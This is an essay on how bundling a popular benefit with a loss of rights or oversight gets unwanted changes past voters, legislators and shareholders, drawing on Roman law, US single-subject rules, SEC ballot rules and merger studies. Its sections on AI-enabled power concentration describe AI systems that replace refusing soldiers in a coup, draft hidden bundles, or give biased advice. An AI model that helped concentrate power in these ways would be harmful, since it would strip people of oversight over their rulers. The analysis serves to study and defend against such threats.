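# Bundling popular benefits with losses of rights or oversight as a route to AI-enabled power concentration

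## What bundling is and how it could help concentrate power

Bundling means joining two or more measures so that people must accept or refuse them together. A legislature does so when it puts unrelated subjects into one bill, a government does so when it puts a whole new constitution to a single yes-or-no vote, and a company does so when one click covers both the use of an app and the sale of the user's data. Most bundles do no harm, and nobody could negotiate a budget or a peace treaty if every clause needed separate approval.

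Some bundles, though, combine a popular benefit with a harmful part that removes a right or a check on power. Most of those deciding would accept the benefit on its own but would probably refuse the harmful part. The check is usually some form of oversight, meaning the power of courts, legislatures, auditors, voters or users to inspect, challenge or reverse a decision. This matters to AI researchers because they worry that a small group could use AI systems to gain control that nobody else can challenge, and popular agreement is one way to gain it.

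Two votes in Venezuela suggest how much bundling can matter. In 2007 President Hugo Chávez asked voters to let presidents run for re-election without limit, and lost. *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* (Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) attributes the defeat to a student movement, opposition pressure, and the proposal's failure to give mayors and governors the same right, which left Chávez's local allies with little reason to bring out their voters. Two years later he included mayors and governors in a new proposal and won. Other things also changed in those two years, so this evidence is only suggestive.

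### Bundles and related practices

A rider is a provision that legislators attach to a bill on another subject so that it passes with the bill. For example, a flood relief bill might have enough votes to pass, while a clause exempting an agency from audits does not. If legislators attach the clause to the bill, they create a bundle, and anyone who wants the flood relief has to accept the exemption too.

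In logrolling, legislators trade support. For example, a member from the coast votes for a mountain road, and the member from the mountains votes for a harbour in return. They don't need a bundle to do this, since they can promise to support each other's bills on different days. Gilbert, in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, argues that logrolling is not necessarily harmful and that riding is a distinct and more threatening practice. One difference is that both members in a trade get something for what they gave up, while with a rider the supporters of flood relief get only the bill they could have passed anyway. Gilbert also points out that the public can see a compromise more easily when it is packed into one act than when it is spread over several. Logrolling and riding can be hard to tell apart in practice, and Briffault, in *The Single-Subject Rule*, doubts that courts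 can do so reliably.

A bundle differs from a bribe in who gets the benefit. Under the United States federal statute, a bribe is anything of value that someone gives, offers or promises to a public official to influence an official act, so the official benefits at the public's expense. In a bundle, the benefit can go openly to the same people who make the decision and then lose the check on power. The law professor Rosalind Dixon nevertheless uses the word "bribe" for constitutional packages that join new rights to stronger presidents or ruling parties. In *Los Derechos Constitucionales como sobornos* ("Constitutional Rights as Bribes"), Dixon makes the comparison because political elites induce the social movements that support such packages to do something they would normally refuse to do as democratic actors, but does not accuse the movements of dishonesty.

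Elected leaders can also weaken the checks on their power gradually, through legal steps. Political scientists call this executive aggrandizement, and it often happens without any bundle. Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask how a catastrophe can result from steps that people do not resist in time. People could in principle reject each small step by itself, whereas a bundle can get a large change through at once because refusing it means losing the benefit. The two methods also work together. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, review a model by William Howell and colleagues in which a leader who is refused new powers still keeps those gained from the last successful request. Each concession therefore raises the starting point for the next, and a leader could use a bundle to win the first one.

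### How people come to accept the harmful part

People may accept the harmful part of a bundle because they cannot vote on it separately, because they do not notice the loss, or because they notice it but think the benefit is worth it. All three kinds of voter can take part in the same referendum, which is one reason its result is hard to interpret.

Take the lack of a separate vote first, with some made-up numbers. A pension increase is worth 10 to a voter, and the end of court review of the government costs her 6. On two ballots she takes the pension, keeps the courts and is 10 better off. On one ballot the best she can get is 4. The government could have paid the pension with the courts intact. She loses the other 6 because the agenda-setter, whoever decides which measures go to a vote and which go together, never offered her that choice. (With some patterns of preference a package can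 even pass although majorities oppose every item in it.)

The obvious remedy is to hold separate votes on the benefit and on the loss of rights or oversight. Forty-one American states have constitutional single-subject rules, which limit each bill to one subject, and the Ohio Legislative Service Commission lists preventing logrolling and riders among the aims of Ohio's rule. Dixon recommends "unbundling" constitutional amendments for much the same reason, but concedes that this is not a complete solution and may only slow some changes.

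A second ballot helps much less when people do not notice the loss. Riedl and colleagues write that omnibus bills, which cover many subjects, can mix innocent and positive changes with ones that erode democracy, and that this confuses opposition parties as well as citizens. Splitting the bill would make it shorter, but a clause that looks innocuous would still pass by itself. The loss may even be part of a measure that appears to extend rights. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Przeworski gives examples of seemingly democratic acts meant to give the incumbent an electoral advantage, including changes under Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey that made it possible or easier for citizens abroad to vote. Such changes are hard to oppose because letting more people vote is a real gain.

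Reading the text carefully may not be enough either. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Chiopris and colleagues in which voters can see a proposed reform but not why the leader wants it. An "ideologue" wants the new powers only to carry out a policy, while a "closet autocrat" also wants them for their own sake. Both may propose the same reform, the largest that voters will tolerate, and voters who approve it can regret it later. Time to read, plain summaries and independent analysis help by giving voters more information. When voters don't know a leader's intentions, they also need a way to reverse the decision once they find out.

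Some people understand the loss and accept it. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2011) gives one reason this can be sensible. Checks reduce the private gains ("rents") that politicians can extract from office, which also makes politicians cheaper for a rich elite to bribe or influence. In a country with weak institutions, a majority that wants redistribution may therefore prefer a president whom neither the checks nor the elite can restrain, even if he enriches himself somewhat. The paper supports this with case studies of Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela and with survey data from Latin America. These voters would remove the checks even if they could vote on them separately, because removing them is how they expect to get redistribution.

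Voters also knowingly accept bundles that nobody can split into separate votes. An election, for example, joins a candidate's policies to the candidate's conduct. In a model by Milan Svolik that Grillo and colleagues restate, informed voters care about policy but dislike electoral manipulation, and they penalize the incumbent by the square of the amount of manipulation. Manipulation of 0.5 therefore lowers the incumbent's appeal to each of them by 0.25. A voter who prefers the incumbent's policies to the challenger's by 0.4 still supports the incumbent, while one who prefers them by only 0.1 switches to the challenger. The more voters there are with strong policy preferences, the more an incumbent can manipulate the election and still win. Luo and Przeworski reach a related result without assuming that anyone values democracy for itself. In their account, citizens "knowingly consent" to its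 erosion when they find the incumbent appealing enough. Security can have the same effect as policy. In a model by Gratton and Lee, voters choose an authoritarian leader when they think an attack or disaster is likely enough, and the leader may then censor information to keep them afraid.

Better summaries will not stop people from making a trade they understand and want. The remaining options are to limit what a majority can give away, for example by requiring a larger majority or letting courts strike down some constitutional amendments, or to remove the reason for the trade, which on Acemoglu and colleagues' account would mean curbing the elite's influence over politicians. Dixon notes that many courts outside the United States accept that a constitutional amendment can itself be unconstitutional, but that striking down amendments works only where courts are fairly independent and opposition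 movements can rally behind their rulings. It also has a drawback that the other remedies lack, because it overrules people who know what they are choosing.

### The commitment problem

Even when people understand what they are trading away, the party that gains power by promising a benefit may later withdraw it, and people will have given up the check that might have stopped the withdrawal. Economists call this a commitment problem because the party cannot credibly bind itself to keep the promise.

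Dixon explains why new constitutional rights are especially likely to go unenforced under a dominant party. When two parties compete, each has a reason to respect constitutional limits, because the other may retaliate once in office. A dominant party faces no such threat. It also controls appointments to the courts and other bodies that would enforce the new rights, and it can direct police and prosecutors against protesters who demand them. Dixon accepts that the rights can still do some good under dominant parties by giving marginalised groups a language for their claims. But Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* that adding rights to a constitution can give governments excuses to ignore the rights they dislike. In that case, the new rights might damage protections that people already had.

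Laboratory evidence also suggests that commitment matters. The political Coase theorem holds that, without transaction costs, people should agree on efficient policies however bargaining power is distributed among them. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports an experiment in which groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when making those commitments required a shift of political power. A laboratory game cannot establish how large the effect is in a real constitution, but this result suggests that the problem is more than theoretical.

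Much can depend on how long the benefit in a bundle lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is worth 10 a year, that people discount the future at 5% a year, and that the lost check is worth 100. If the benefit lasts forever, its present value is 10/0.05 = 200, so accepting the bundle leaves people 100 better off.

Now suppose that the benefit faces a 25% annual hazard of repeal and never comes back once repealed. The hazard acts like extra discounting, because the later a payment is due, the less likely it is to arrive. The present value becomes 10/(0.05 + 0.25), or about 33. Accepting the bundle, with its text unchanged, now leaves people about 67 worse off.

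At a hazard of 5% a year, the benefit is worth exactly 100, the same as the check people give up for it, so even a benefit expected to last twenty years only breaks even. People may well estimate the hazard from experience under the old institutions. If courts and an opposition used to hold it at 2%, the benefit looks worth about 143 and the bundle looks like a good deal. But accepting the bundle weakens the courts and the opposition, so the hazard afterwards is likely to be higher than the one people used to decide.

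The figure of 100 for the check is the weakest part of the calculation. In Luo and Przeworski's model, the value of democracy comes entirely from the ability to replace today's leader with a better one later, so it depends on how good the alternatives are likely to be. The check would also be worth less if people could win it back. This happened in Ecuador, where, according to Riedl and colleagues, President Lenín Moreno used a referendum to repeal the indefinite re-election adopted under his predecessor, Rafael Correa.

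### Concentrating power with AI, and the route through consent

In the most extreme version of the worry about AI, people could no longer hope to win the check back. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines AI-enabled power concentration as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. It describes several forces that could lead there and strengthen one another. People might use AI to seize control of existing institutions. Automation might make a company or country rich enough to bypass those institutions, while governments that no longer depend on workers' taxes might lose a reason to serve those workers. Most people might also lose the ability to understand what is happening, because of secrecy, the speed of events, persuasion campaigns or biased advice from AI systems.

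In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set out three conditions for extreme power concentration: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A somewhat broader definition is more useful for studying bundles, in which a small group gains lasting, unaccountable control over one country or the whole world with the help of AI systems. This outcome is not certain, and 80,000 Hours gives reasons why power might stay spread out, including competition between AI developers and current power holders' efforts to keep their power.

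Entrenchment makes the commitment problem worse. 80,000 Hours argues that secure rulers would feel "a strong temptation to backtrack" whenever other people's interests became inconvenient, and would face no consequences for doing so. But the profile also says that AI might create so much wealth that keeping everyone comfortable would cost the rulers very little, and that rulers who cannot lose power have less reason to repress anyone. The hazard of repeal in the calculation above might then be low, though it would still depend on what the rulers wanted.

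A coup takes power without a vote. Tunisia's president Kais Saied came close to a classic coup in 2021 when he dismissed the prime minister and closed parliament. Riedl and colleagues distinguish such an "executive power grab" from "plebiscitary override", in which a popular leader without a majority in the legislature gets around it by referendum. A power grab is visible from the start, and it can fail if the army refuses to go along. Dixon adds that illegal seizures of power can bring expulsion from international organisations, loss of foreign finance and prosecution. A leader who calls a referendum may lose it, but one who wins avoids most of these problems and can answer critics by pointing to the result, even if many of those who voted yes wanted only the benefit.

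A coup can overlap with the route through consent. Saied soon held a referendum on a new constitution to legitimise what he had already done, and 80,000 Hours calls the line between backsliding and an executive coup "blurry and political". But AI would have to help with different tasks in each. Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part in a coup. The route through consent requires someone to find a benefit that people want, attach a loss of oversight to it, and get the package past voters, legislators or users.

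AI might make such bundles easier to design, easier to pass or harder to notice. This might happen inside an AI-run institution, a public or private body in which AI systems draft, choose or carry out the rules, or through AI advisers, the systems that people consult on how to vote or what to sign. But an adviser could also find a clause on page 300 that a tired voter would have missed, so whether AI helps or hinders bundling does not depend on the technology alone.

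## Rules requiring separate votes, from Rome to company ballots

The rule requiring a separate vote on each measure is more than two thousand years old. It appears in Roman law, in most American state constitutions and in the regulations for company ballots. The evidence on whether it works is better for companies than for legislatures, because companies hold thousands of votes a year and publish the results.

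### The Roman ban on mixed bills

In 98 BC the consuls Quintus Caecilius Metellus Nepos and Titus Didius introduced the lex Caecilia Didia. It banned "stuffed" laws (*leges saturae*), which joined unrelated subjects, and required a waiting period between the publication of a bill and the vote. Scholars disagree over whether this period was 24 days or 17. Two years earlier the tribune Saturninus had used force to pass land grants for veterans, and the new law was meant to make such hasty legislation harder. The waiting period gave citizens time to find out what was in a bill, but the ban on mixed bills mattered more to those who had read the bill and wanted all but one clause.

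The best-known explanation of the ban comes from Cicero, who had a personal stake in it. The tribune Clodius had driven him into exile and consecrated a shrine on the site of his house. After his return, Cicero asked Rome's priests to give the site back and argued that Clodius's legislation was invalid. In that speech he asked what the Caecilian and Didian law was for, if not to spare the people from having "either to accept what it dislikes, or refuse what it wants" (translation from the website Attalus).

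Cicero's example was a law by Clodius that both seized the property of the king of Cyprus and restored a group of exiles to Byzantium. Cicero argued that the people might have accepted the seizure and rejected the exiles' return. Clodius defended the law by saying that he had entrusted both tasks to the same man. In reply, Cicero imagined a law that sent one man to collect money in Asia and then to Spain, let him stand for consul, and gave him the province of Syria. He asked whether all of that would be a single matter because it concerned one person.

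The ban had some force, but its effect evidently depended on who was in a position to enforce it. In 91 BC the tribune Marcus Livius Drusus carried a group of reforms, and the consul Lucius Marcius Philippus had them annulled on the ground that they broke the rule against mixed bills. Historians often treat the annulment as a major cause of the war that followed between Rome and its Italian allies. But the rule did not stop Clodius a generation later, even though a second statute had reinforced it in 62 BC. Later still, in *Philippics, 5.7*, Cicero complained that Mark Antony had pushed through a law that nobody had properly published, and demanded to know where the Caecilian and Didian law was.

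### Single-subject rules in modern constitutions

Houston, in *Twenty-Six Amendments, but Only One Vote*, dates the rule in the United States to 1844 and counts forty-three states that now have some form of it, slightly more than the forty-one mentioned earlier. Forty of them also require a bill's title to state its subject. Houston takes three purposes for the rule from Gilbert's work: preventing logrolling, preventing riders, and making legislation easier for citizens and their representatives to follow. The third doesn't always go with the other two, since a bill with three short, unrelated clauses may be easy to follow, and a bill on one subject can run to hundreds of pages that hardly anyone reads.

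A few national constitutions have similar rules. Switzerland requires "cohesion of subject matter" in federal popular initiatives (proposals that citizens can bring to a national vote) and in parliamentary measures that go to a referendum. Portugal limits each referendum to one subject. Houston also lists Ireland and Australia, but their clauses are more limited. Ireland's keeps unrelated proposals out of a bill that amends the constitution, but its wording allows several amendments in the same bill. Australia's applies only to tax laws.

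There is also an international standard, the Venice Commission's *Code of Good Practice on Referendums*. The Commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, and election observers use its guidance to judge referendums. The code's "unity of content" rule requires an "intrinsic connection" between the parts of a question, so that voters need not accept or refuse unconnected provisions as a whole. The rule exempts the total revision of a constitution or a law. This makes sense because the parts of a new constitution depend on one another, so voters could not sensibly approve only half of them.

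But the code also treats revising several chapters at once as a total revision. Houston reads this as requiring governments to split up amendments that cover several chapters. The wording instead suggests that such amendments fall under the exception for total revisions. If so, a government that may not combine two unrelated amendments in one vote could escape the rule by adding more, and the twenty-six amendments that Turkey put to a single vote in 2010 might have qualified for the exception.

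### What counts as one subject

Clodius and Cicero were arguing about how to define a single matter, and judges still have this problem. Houston quotes an opinion in *Manduley v. Superior Court*, a 2002 California case, that almost any two measures share a subject if someone defines the subject abstractly enough. "Public safety" could cover both police pensions and limits on court review. But if judges defined subjects narrowly enough, hardly any bill would satisfy a single-subject rule.

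In *Forum for Equality PAC v. McKeithen* (2005), Louisiana's supreme court upheld a voter-approved amendment that banned both same-sex marriage and same-sex civil unions, ruling that the two were one subject. The decision is easy to defend because both concern the legal recognition of couples. But a voter who opposed same-sex marriage and had no objection to civil unions could not express that view on the ballot.

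Robert Cooter and Michael Gilbert have proposed a test based on how voters decide rather than on a measure's wording. As Houston describes it, judges should ask whether a voter could decide on one part of a proposal without knowing whether the other parts would become law. If so, that part is a separate subject. For example, most people would want to know whether a tax will pass before voting on the programme it pays for, so the two belong together. The test is clearer than an argument over labels, but judges still have to guess what voters think, and voters differ. One person might support a ban on same-sex marriage only if civil unions remained available, while another might have a separate opinion on each.

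A more serious limitation is that the harmful part of a bundle may belong to the same subject as the benefit. Suppose a bill creates an agency to pay a new benefit and also exempts the agency's decisions from appeal. Nobody can judge the exemption without knowing whether the agency will exist, so the bill would probably count as a single subject under Cooter and Gilbert's test. Single-subject rules work much better against unrelated riders than against a loss of oversight over the programme people want.

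### Compromise, and whether the rules change anything

The main argument for allowing mixed bills is that they make compromise possible. Houston cites Dixon's point that logrolling can take account of how strongly people feel, which an ordinary vote cannot. Suppose each of three districts wants a project that is worth 8 to it but harms each of the other two by 3. In separate votes, every project loses by two to one, even though its benefit exceeds its total harm by 2. If all three go into one bill, each district gains 8 and loses 6, so everyone can support it.

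The same method can also pass projects that do more harm than good, as each project would if it cost the other two districts 5 each instead of 3. Two districts could still put their projects in one bill and pass it by two votes to one. They would gain 3 each, and the third district would lose 10.

This defence is stronger for legislatures than for referendums. Legislators can bargain over what goes into a bill, and one who dislikes the result can offer another trade. Millions of voters can't negotiate with one another, so they can only accept or reject the whole package. A referendum's drafters can bargain on the voters' behalf beforehand, as they might in a peace settlement, and a strict single-subject rule could then undo an agreement that all sides want. But when one party controls the drafting, there may have been no such agreement to protect.

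It is hard to establish whether single-subject rules change which laws pass, partly because so few states lack such a rule and can serve as a comparison. Houston takes the rules' survival in so many states as proof that they work, but a rule may also survive because legislators find it easy to satisfy. Gilbert's study of how judges decide single-subject disputes provides more useful evidence. It found that judges' ideology influences their rulings in unclear cases, but that the law matters too. The rule therefore seems to constrain judges, but this doesn't show that legislatures write different bills because of it.

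Courts can also soften the rule. Daniel Boger, another scholar Houston discusses, recommends that when a law has two plausible readings and only one covers a single subject, judges should adopt that reading and uphold the law. This avoids striking down useful legislation over a doubtful clause, but it also makes adding such a clause less risky.

### The company ballot and the rules of 1992

In an American company, only the board of directors can propose a change to the charter, the company's founding document. Shareholders can accept or reject the proposal but cannot amend it. The directors therefore set the agenda, and many of the changes they propose affect how easily shareholders can remove them from the board.

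*Quieting the Shareholders' Voice* (Cox, Ferri and colleagues, 2016) recounts how managers used this position in the 1980s to gain control of their companies. They offered shareholders a small immediate dividend together with a new share structure that gave the managers controlling votes. Shareholders generally agreed, giving up the chance that a buyer might later pay a premium for the company. Cox and colleagues remark that managers would have had no need to combine the two parts if both had been good for shareholders.

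They also summarise the law professor Jeffrey Gordon's argument that such an offer is not simply a fair trade. Managers often own a large block of shares. If they have 30% of the votes, for instance, they need only a little over 20% more, which is less than a third of the votes held by other shareholders. A benefit that is hard to value helps them, because estimates of its worth will vary widely and they need to win over only the shareholders who value it most.

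In 1992 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted two "unbundling rules". Companies must identify each separate matter on the ballot, even if it is related to another, and must give shareholders boxes to approve it, reject it or abstain. The SEC said that shareholders should be able to tell directors what they think of each item, and that they should not have to accept something they dislike to get something they want. The second reason is almost exactly Cicero's point. However, the rules allow a company to make one proposal conditional on approval of another.

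Koppel, a shareholder in a company that owned a building, sued under the rules, and the case reached a federal appeals court in 1999. The company had asked for a single vote on selling the building and how to divide the money. Koppel wanted the sale but thought the division was unfair. The court decided that shareholders could sue over such ballots and that the SEC had shown a strong preference for more voting items over fewer. It did not decide whether this ballot broke the rules, and a jury later found for the defendants.

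The best-known case is *Greenlight Capital v. Apple* (2013). Greenlight, a hedge fund, wanted Apple to pass some of its large cash holdings to shareholders by issuing a new kind of preferred share. Apple's board had "blank check" authority to issue such shares without a shareholder vote. The board rejected the idea and asked shareholders to remove this authority. It combined this change with three others in one proposal: requiring majority voting in director elections, giving the shares a nominal face value, and deleting obsolete text.

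Apple argued that the changes were technical or favoured shareholders. The court sided with Greenlight, reasoning that the rules protect shareholders' ability to express a view on each item as well as their freedom from coercion, so a company can break them even with a package that is good for shareholders. Nobody therefore has to decide in advance which part of a package is harmful, which is a problem for both single-subject rules and bans aimed only at harmful bundles.

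The SEC then loosened its position in guidance issued in 2014. It said it would not ordinarily object if a company combined any number of minor changes with one important change, or combined matters that were "inextricably intertwined". It also let companies combine several changes to a share-based pay plan. Cox and colleagues object that managers in the 1980s could easily have called the dividend and the new share structure intertwined. They see little reason for the leniency, because a company already sending out ballots can add another line at almost no cost.

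One example from Cox and colleagues suggests that a separate vote can change the outcome. The online discount company Groupon asked shareholders to increase the total number of shares available for its pay plan, and separately to raise the maximum that one person could receive. Shareholders approved the larger total but rejected the higher individual limit. Cox and colleagues argue that the 2014 guidance would have let Groupon put both changes into one proposal.

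### Staggered boards and mergers

The clearest evidence that bundling gets unpopular changes past voters concerns staggered boards. Many companies elect all their directors every year, but those with staggered boards typically elect only a third, so shareholders need two annual meetings to replace a majority.

This matters most in a hostile takeover, when someone tries to buy a company against its directors' wishes. The directors can block the purchase with a "poison pill", a plan that stays in force until they withdraw it. The bidder can get around this by persuading shareholders to elect new directors who will withdraw the plan. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, point out that a staggered board makes the bidder wait at least a year and win two elections far apart in time. Shareholders lose a quick way to remove directors and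 some of the pressure that the threat of a takeover puts on managers.

Bebchuk and Kamar (2010), in *Bundling and Entrenchment*, studied 393 mergers of public companies announced from 1995 through 2007. Shareholders then strongly opposed staggered boards and generally would not approve one on its own. But they also had to vote on mergers, and a merger determines the combined company's charter, which can be the surviving company's existing charter or, if the merger creates a new company, one written by the merger's planners.

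Both routes tended to lead to staggered boards. When only one of the merging companies had a staggered board, that company was significantly more likely to be chosen as the survivor. A new company created by the merger was significantly more likely to have a staggered board than the companies that formed it. According to Cox and colleagues' summary of the study, the tendency was most prominent when the combined company had a new or amended charter, because planners had the most freedom in those cases.

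Planners may choose which company survives for reasons unrelated to its board, such as tax or the value of its name. Those reasons explain less well why a staggered board would appear in a charter that the planners wrote themselves. Still, Bebchuk and Kamar could not observe how the same shareholders would have voted on the staggered board alone. They infer this from votes at other companies, which is plausible because opposition to staggered boards was so widespread.

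In 2011 the American company Alkermes merged with a division of the Irish company Elan. Alkermes shareholders had elected all the directors every year, but after the merger they had a staggered board. Alkermes did not put this change to a separate vote, so anyone who approved the merger also approved the staggered board. In 2015 the SEC issued new guidance requiring a separate vote on changes like this. Cox and colleagues, writing soon afterwards, could not yet tell whether bundling would become less common.

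Researchers have argued for years about whether staggered boards harm shareholders. Critics say they protect bad managers, while defenders say they let directors plan for the long term and negotiate a better price from a buyer. Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2014) found that companies with staggered boards tend to be worth less than others, perhaps because weaker companies are more likely to adopt them, but that a company's value rises after it adopts one. Amihud, Schmid and Solomon, in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2018), used data on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013 and found no significant average effect in either direction after controlling for other features of the companies. They think a staggered board helps some companies and damages others. Karpoff and Wittry (2023), reviewing research on takeover defences in general, conclude that the costs and benefits vary between companies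 and over a company's life.

There is less doubt that staggered boards protect directors. *Do Classified Boards Deter Takeovers?*, a study of merger waves, found that staggered, or "classified," boards reduce a company's exposure to takeovers. So the mergers that Bebchuk and Kamar studied weakened a check on directors. Shareholders would probably have rejected this change in a separate vote, but it may not have cost them money on average. Bebchuk and Kamar's study is good evidence that bundling can get around a voting requirement, but much weaker evidence about how much harm results.

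### How often companies bundle, and how shareholders respond

Cox and colleagues studied two groups of proposals, unrelated to mergers, that management put to a vote at large American companies between 2003 and 2012. One group was assorted changes to charters and bylaws (a company's internal rules), and the other was proposals to abolish staggered boards. The researchers had enough information to classify 1,349 proposals, and used four definitions of bundling, from broad to narrow. They called an item "material" if it significantly affected shareholders' rights, which they judged mainly by the standards of good practice used in governance ratings and by large investors and professional voting advisers.

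| What the proposal contained | Number | Share of the 1,349 | Average vote against |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one item ("generic") | 388 | 28.8% | 4.2% |
| More than one item, at least one of them material ("material") | 317 | 23.5% | 4.7% |
| Two or more material items ("multiple material") | 252 | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| More than one item, at least one of them material and reducing shareholders' rights ("negative") | 84 | 6.2% | 13.6% |

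Cox and colleagues deliberately chose proposals in which bundling was likely and left out the elections of directors that make up most of what shareholders vote on, so these percentages do not describe company ballots in general. Most of the 388 bundles they found also look harmless, since 304 contained no material item that reduced shareholders' rights. Ninety-two of them abolished a staggered board and also let shareholders remove directors without showing cause, which both make directors easier to replace.

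Fewer proposals joined a popular benefit to a harmful part, the pattern that matters most here. Cox and colleagues counted 148 items that reduced shareholders' rights, 55 of which shared a proposal with an item that expanded them. At most 55 proposals, about 4% of the sample, can therefore have had this form. The most common harmful item gave directors and officers more protection from personal liability.

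In 2011, for example, Life Technologies proposed abolishing its staggered board, a change shareholders generally like. The same proposal restricted where shareholders could sue and changed the terms for preferred shares in a way that could help directors resist a takeover. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest of the firms that advise investors on how to vote, viewed both additions negatively but recommended the package because it considered ending the staggered board more important. Only 0.7% of votes went against the proposal.

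ISS's stated policy is to weigh the good and bad parts of a bundle and support it if the net effect is positive, although it has sometimes rejected a package for one bad item. Its main competitor, Glass Lewis, seems to weigh the net effect as well. This is reasonable advice for an investor who can only vote yes or no, but Cox and colleagues point out that it rewards a board for adding something bad to something good, as long as the good part is bigger. They want advisers to oppose every improper bundle, including those that would benefit shareholders overall. An investor who followed their advice would sometimes lose a good package, in the hope that boards would stop offering bad ones.

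Weighing the parts of a bundle against each other is also difficult. In 2004 the bank BB&T proposed to abolish its staggered board and make directors easier to remove, but also to let the board fill the resulting vacancies and change the bylaws without a shareholder vote. ISS advised voting against the package and Glass Lewis advised voting for it. Where Cox and colleagues had both firms' advice, at least one firm objected to 46 bundles, but both objected to only 17 of these.

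Shareholders rarely objected to a bundle unless the adviser ISS did. The average vote against was 2.3% when ISS supported a bundle and 25.7% when it opposed one. This gap may partly exist because ISS opposes proposals that shareholders would have disliked anyway. Only 7 of the 31 bundles that ISS opposed failed. Its reports explicitly mentioned the bundling in just 12.9% of cases, and in 28.2% of those that included a loss of shareholders' rights. The SEC receives thousands of these ballots within two or three months each year, so its staff can't examine every one closely, though software might help them.

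As with referendums, we can't infer from the low opposition how many of the harmful items would have failed in separate votes, because shareholders who overlooked an item vote the same way as those who accepted it.

### Approving a merger and giving up a lawsuit

In the cases so far, the harmful part appeared somewhere in the documents that shareholders received. *Explicit and Implicit Bundling in Shareholder Voting on Cleansing Acts* (Kahan and Rock, 2025) describes a bundle that courts created afterwards by deciding what a vote means. In *Corwin v. KKR* (2015), the supreme court of Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, held that directors sued for mishandling a merger have a full defence if a fully informed and uncoerced majority of shareholders without a conflict of interest approved it. The rule does not apply in the same way when a controlling shareholder has a conflict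 of interest.

When shareholders vote on a merger, the only question on the ballot is whether to merge. But approval also "cleanses" the directors' conduct, so shareholders largely lose the ability to challenge it in court. Kahan and Rock call this implicit bundling and argue that a vote for a merger gives very little information about whether the directors behaved properly.

Suppose a share is worth $40 without the merger and the buyer offers $50. An honest sale would have brought $55, but the chief executive was negotiating for a job with the buyer. A shareholder who knows all this should still vote for the merger, because $50 is better than $40. Her vote doesn't mean she thinks $50 was fair, and she would still like to sue for the other $5. Under *Corwin* she can't both approve the merger and sue, even though a lawsuit over the $5 need not stop the merger.

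Kahan and Rock suggest holding one vote on the merger and another on whether to clear the directors. They recognise that *Corwin* may be useful in practice because it appears to have discouraged weak lawsuits, and courts can still step in if directors withheld information or coerced shareholders. It is unclear how many strong claims *Corwin* also blocks.

Their proposal would let the board make the merger conditional on the second vote. They call this "coupling", to distinguish it from bundling, where there is only one vote. The SEC's rules also permit coupling. It does not give people the same choice as independent votes. If the voter in the earlier pension example had separate ballots on the pension and the courts, but the government would pay the pension only if both passed, her best outcome would still be worth 4 instead of 10. A similar problem arises under rules on consent to data use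 when a service depends on a separate agreement.

Coupling does force the board to ask openly for the protection it wants. It also lets the board limit the request to particular conduct and lets a court examine whether the condition was coercive. Kahan and Rock think a board would have considerable freedom to ask shareholders to give up claims against the buyer. But a board that made an attractive merger conditional on shareholders forgiving the board's own conduct would probably breach its duty to them.

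## How package votes can defeat majorities

Separate votes keep unwanted additions out of a bill, but they don't reflect how strongly people feel, as the example of the three districts showed. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their book on constitutional choice, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) consider this a serious defect. They add that trading votes changes the result only when a minority cares more than the majority, because otherwise the majority can match whatever the minority offers.

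Trading votes can also protect a minority. Buchanan and Tullock thought that a national referendum might deny Southern Democrats access to free radio time, but that Congress never would, because the members under threat would promise their votes on other bills to anyone who helped defeat the measure.

Ordinary voters can't easily trade votes, partly because the secret ballot hides whether anyone kept a promise. But a party, or the drafters of a referendum, can offer a package that gives each group something it wants badly enough to tolerate the rest. Buchanan and Tullock call this "implicit logrolling".

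They also explain how wasteful vote trades can hurt even the people who make them. In their main example, a hundred farmers share the cost of repairing local roads, each of which serves only four or five of them. No repair passes in a separate vote, because nearly everyone would be paying for a road they don't use. Trading votes gets the repairs passed, but the farmers then spend too much on them.

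Suppose there are 20 roads with five farmers on each. Repairing a road costs $100, or $1 per farmer, and is worth $12 to each of the five who use it, so the repair is a bad investment that produces only $60 of benefit. But the farmers on any 11 roads have 55 votes, and if they support one another's repairs, each of them pays $11 and gets $12. The farmers on the other roads make similar deals, some with the same partners, until all 20 repairs pass and everyone has paid $20 for something worth $12. A farmer who refused to trade would do even worse, because he would pay for the other roads while his own stayed broken.

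The farmers overspend because a majority can ignore costs that fall on other people. A majority can trade away rights in the same way. If a clause ending court review mainly threatens an unpopular minority, the groups that benefit from the rest of the package may hardly count it against the package.

### A single offer with a bad alternative

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied what happens when voters can only accept or reject a single offer, unlike parties to a trade, who can ask for better terms. Their agenda-setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that voters will approve. How much he can get depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the proposal fails.

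Suppose the median voter wants a school budget of $100 million, and all voters judge a budget by how far it is from the one they want. If a "no" vote would leave the schools with nothing, the median voter will accept any budget up to $200 million, because $0 and $200 million are equally far from $100 million. If a "no" vote would leave them with $60 million, the superintendent can get at most $140 million. If it would leave them with $100 million, he can't get any increase.

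Voters may therefore be better off if officials can raise some money without asking them, since this improves the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal applied the point to a bill in Congress that would have reviewed federal programmes from a budget of zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that it could help agencies whose programmes nobody was willing to lose, because Congress might approve an excessive budget to keep those programmes going.

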